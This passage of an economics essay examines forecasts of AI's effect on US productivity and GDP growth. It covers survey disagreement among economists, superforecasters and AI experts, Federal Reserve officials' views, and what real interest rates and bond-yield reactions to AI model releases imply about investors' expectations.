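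| Economists' median forecast of growth in labour productivity | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Rapid | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| All things considered | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Economists' forecasts fit either a lasting rise in growth (path B) or a one-off gain that is still arriving in 2050 (path A). Productivity growth does not fall between 2030 and 2050 in any row, and in most it rises, which suggests path B. But economists also expect firms to be adopting AI throughout those twenty years. All things considered, they forecast that generative AI will assist with 10 percent of American work hours in 2030 and 40 percent in 2050, an increase of about 1.5 percentage points a year. They expect productivity growth to be about half a percentage point above the 2025 rate. Adoption alone could account for that increase if each assisted hour became a little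 over a third more productive, and controlled studies have found gains of that size.

In the rapid scenario, however, economists expect the share of assisted hours to rise from 24 to 62 percent, or about 1.9 percentage points a year, while productivity grows two points faster than in 2025. Adoption alone could explain the faster growth only if AI more than doubled what people produce in an assisted hour. Otherwise, AI would have to keep improving the work it already does or take over some work entirely.

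### Assuming the same AI

In the survey, people's growth forecasts moved apart when they all assumed the same AI abilities. This suggests that differing views of AI's abilities are not the only reason they disagree about growth.

| Median forecast of US GDP growth, 2045–49 | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid | Typical 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
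| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

The gap between economists' and AI experts' forecasts grows from 0.5 points overall (first column) to 1.8 points under rapid AI progress. The overall gap is smaller because every group considers rapid progress the least likely scenario, so their disagreement about what would happen in that scenario hardly affects their overall forecasts. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance and superforecasters 13 percent.

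Economists also disagree with each other mainly about AI's effects. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for 84 percent, differences between economists about growth in the same scenario for 16 percent, and differences about how likely the scenarios are for 0.3 percent. By this measure, about 98 percent of the disagreement between economists would remain if they agreed on what AI will be able to do. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, concluding that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

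The 98 percent figure is probably somewhat too high. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists who disagree only about which of those is likelier count as disagreeing about AI's effects. But the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are just 0.6 points apart, and a rough calculation suggests this accounts for only about a tenth of the disagreement. Respondents may also have interpreted "rapid" differently. Their written comments suggest many assumed faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

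More of economists' disagreement with forecasters of explosive growth could be about AI's capabilities. When economists assume rapid AI progress, their median growth forecast rises from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, still far below 30 percent. But in that scenario AI surpasses people at *most* tasks, whereas the arguments for explosive growth require it to do nearly all of them, so that few remaining tasks limit growth. A survey could test this by asking how fast the economy would grow if machines could do every job more cheaply than people. In 2024, Korinek modelled an economy with AGI and found that productivity growth could exceed 18 percent a year.

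Economists who expected modest growth even with capable AI most often cited slow adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards them. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting their answers to correct for experience and location made little difference.

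### How good are the forecasters?

No one has a track record of forecasting AI's effect on growth over 25 years. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent in one year of a forecasting tournament run for American intelligence agencies. They stayed accurate over several years, but the questions were about geopolitics and were resolved in far less than 25 years.

AI researchers have repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier. In a survey published in 2018, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2061. It was about 2059 in 2022, and 2047 in a larger survey published in 2024. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022. These revisions suggest that progress was faster than expected, though a revised forecast can still be wrong. Some experts have instead overestimated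 the pace of progress, as Geoffrey Hinton did about radiologists.

Economists would not forecast much faster growth even if they expected faster AI progress. If they raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and kept their other views, their growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise from 2.5 to about 2.9 percent. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts thought rapid progress was more likely than the surveyed economists had, but forecast about the same growth.

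A survey's wording can affect its results more than its date does. In 2023, 64 percent of European economists in a Centre for Macroeconomics poll chose the answer that AI would raise global growth to 4–6 percent over the next decade, but many of them added that they expected a smaller increase.

### Disagreement at the Federal Reserve

American central bankers also disagree, though they have the same data and large research staffs. Rugaber's *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* reports that the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, told a conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 that AI "could supercharge idea generation". If that broadened, he said, growth "could be sustained at a level substantially higher than the long-run average". Despite the word "level", this is a forecast about the growth rate, and it depends on AI speeding up research. His condition that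 idea generation must broaden is important, because the evidence that AI speeds up research has so far come mainly from AI research and mathematics.

Three days earlier, Vice Chair Philip Jefferson had said he expected new technology to raise the economy's productive capacity "substantially but gradually", Asianet Newsable reported. That is a forecast about the level of output. He also reasoned about the level in a November 2025 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements. He argued that if firms used AI only to replace workers, the economy's capacity would still be at least as high as before, even with fewer people employed.

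Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook calls AI a general-purpose technology at least as important as steam and electricity. AI could be that important without raising growth permanently, since American growth returned to about 2 percent after electrification. San Francisco Fed President Mary Daly considers the effect on productivity growth uncertain and stresses that transformations take time.

Warsh and Jefferson could both appear right for decades, because a large, gradual rise in capacity also makes growth faster while it lasts. They disagree more about how AI affects inflation now. Warsh has long argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without raising inflation. Jefferson points out that companies are already buying chips and building data centres, but the gains in capacity are still to come. In July he warned that this extra demand could raise inflation first, according to American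 Banker's *Fed's Jefferson wary of inflationary pressure from AI*. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record.

Jefferson also thinks AI could raise the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it down. Households that expect higher incomes spend more today, and firms that expect higher productivity invest more. Interest rates then have to be higher to keep demand in line with what the economy can produce.

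### The interest-rate test

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use similar reasoning to infer what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing push up the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). The same happens if people expect AI to cause human extinction, because they would not live to spend their savings.

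In the simplest model, the relationship is:

real interest rate = ρ + g / σ

Here ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the growth of consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. This σ is not the elasticity between tasks. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, the real rate is 2 percent if growth is 1 percent a year and 31 percent if growth is 30 percent a year.

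Real rates have stayed far below that. The ten-year American real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. In the original version of their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were also low. They suggested that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

The test is good at ruling out near-certainty but poor at ruling out a moderate chance. If explosive growth made everyone extremely rich, an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them. A bond that pays out in T years is then valuable only if the explosion doesn't happen. If investors give it a probability p, the yearly yield rises by roughly:

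extra yield ≈ −ln(1 − p) / T

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth within 30 years would add about 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year real interest rate, and a 50 percent chance would add about 2.3 points. Even if expectations of extinction or explosive growth had accounted for the entire 1.6 percent real rate at the end of 2022, the implied chance of either happening within ten years would have been only about 15 percent. The actual chance could be higher if other forces were holding rates down.

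Past data support the link between expected growth and real interest rates. Using survey forecasts from 89 countries and data on inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues find that when expected growth rises by one percentage point, real rates rise by about half a point on average. But expected growth explains at most 27 percent of the variation in real rates, and usually much less.

In principle, interest rates could distinguish a one-off gain from a lasting rise in growth. Growth is one percentage point higher for the first ten years on both path A and path B, so ten-year real rates should rise by about half a percentage point on either. Only path B would also raise the rates investors demand for lending between years ten and thirty. In practice, ordinary movements in the bond market could easily hide a half-point rise.

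### Why real rates are hard to interpret

Real interest rates can rise without a change in expected growth. Governments in Europe and Japan are borrowing more, partly for defence, and companies are borrowing to build data centres. The insurer MetLife thinks the investment boom is pulling real rates up. Higher rates could reflect the cost of building AI rather than confidence in what AI will do. Ageing populations also affect rates, because people save for longer retirements.

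Inflation is a smaller problem if researchers use inflation-linked bonds, which compensate investors for rising prices. These bonds' yields still include a premium for uncertainty about future rates, and they are harder to sell than ordinary bonds.

Rapid growth might also fail to reduce saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. If growth brings new goods, such as cures for currently untreatable diseases, even very rich people could still find an extra dollar valuable and want to save. The same would be true if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours.

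In a February 2026 poll of economists by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, nearly 60 percent said AI would probably have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, according to *Divergent*, a newsletter from the asset manager Robeco. This is consistent with the modest growth forecasts in the survey.

Share prices are an even less reliable measure of expected growth. Faster growth would raise future profits, but the higher interest rates it brings would make those profits worth less today. A few AI companies could also become very valuable without the economy growing any faster. Corporate spending on AI points to higher expectations than bond yields do. In a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter, the investment plans of large technology companies, combined with industry forecasts, imply high expected GDP growth, though with great uncertainty.

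### How bonds respond to new AI models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) measure how American government bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had taken the releases as a sign of faster growth.

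The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. The pattern remained when Andrews and Farboodi left out up to three releases at a time and allowed for other economic news. But with only 30 dates, coincidence is harder to rule out than in a larger sample.

In their simplest model, the average release lowered either investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. The first reading is hard to accept in full. If the reductions from all 30 releases had been permanent, they would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, from the usual 2 percent to about 0.5 percent.

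Yields could also fall for other reasons while expected growth rises. AI could shift wealth towards people who own shares, leaving households that rely on safe bonds with worse prospects. The shareholders could save much of their gains and put some into bonds. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell which explanation is right, so the falls show that bond investors respond to AI news, but not what growth rate they expect.
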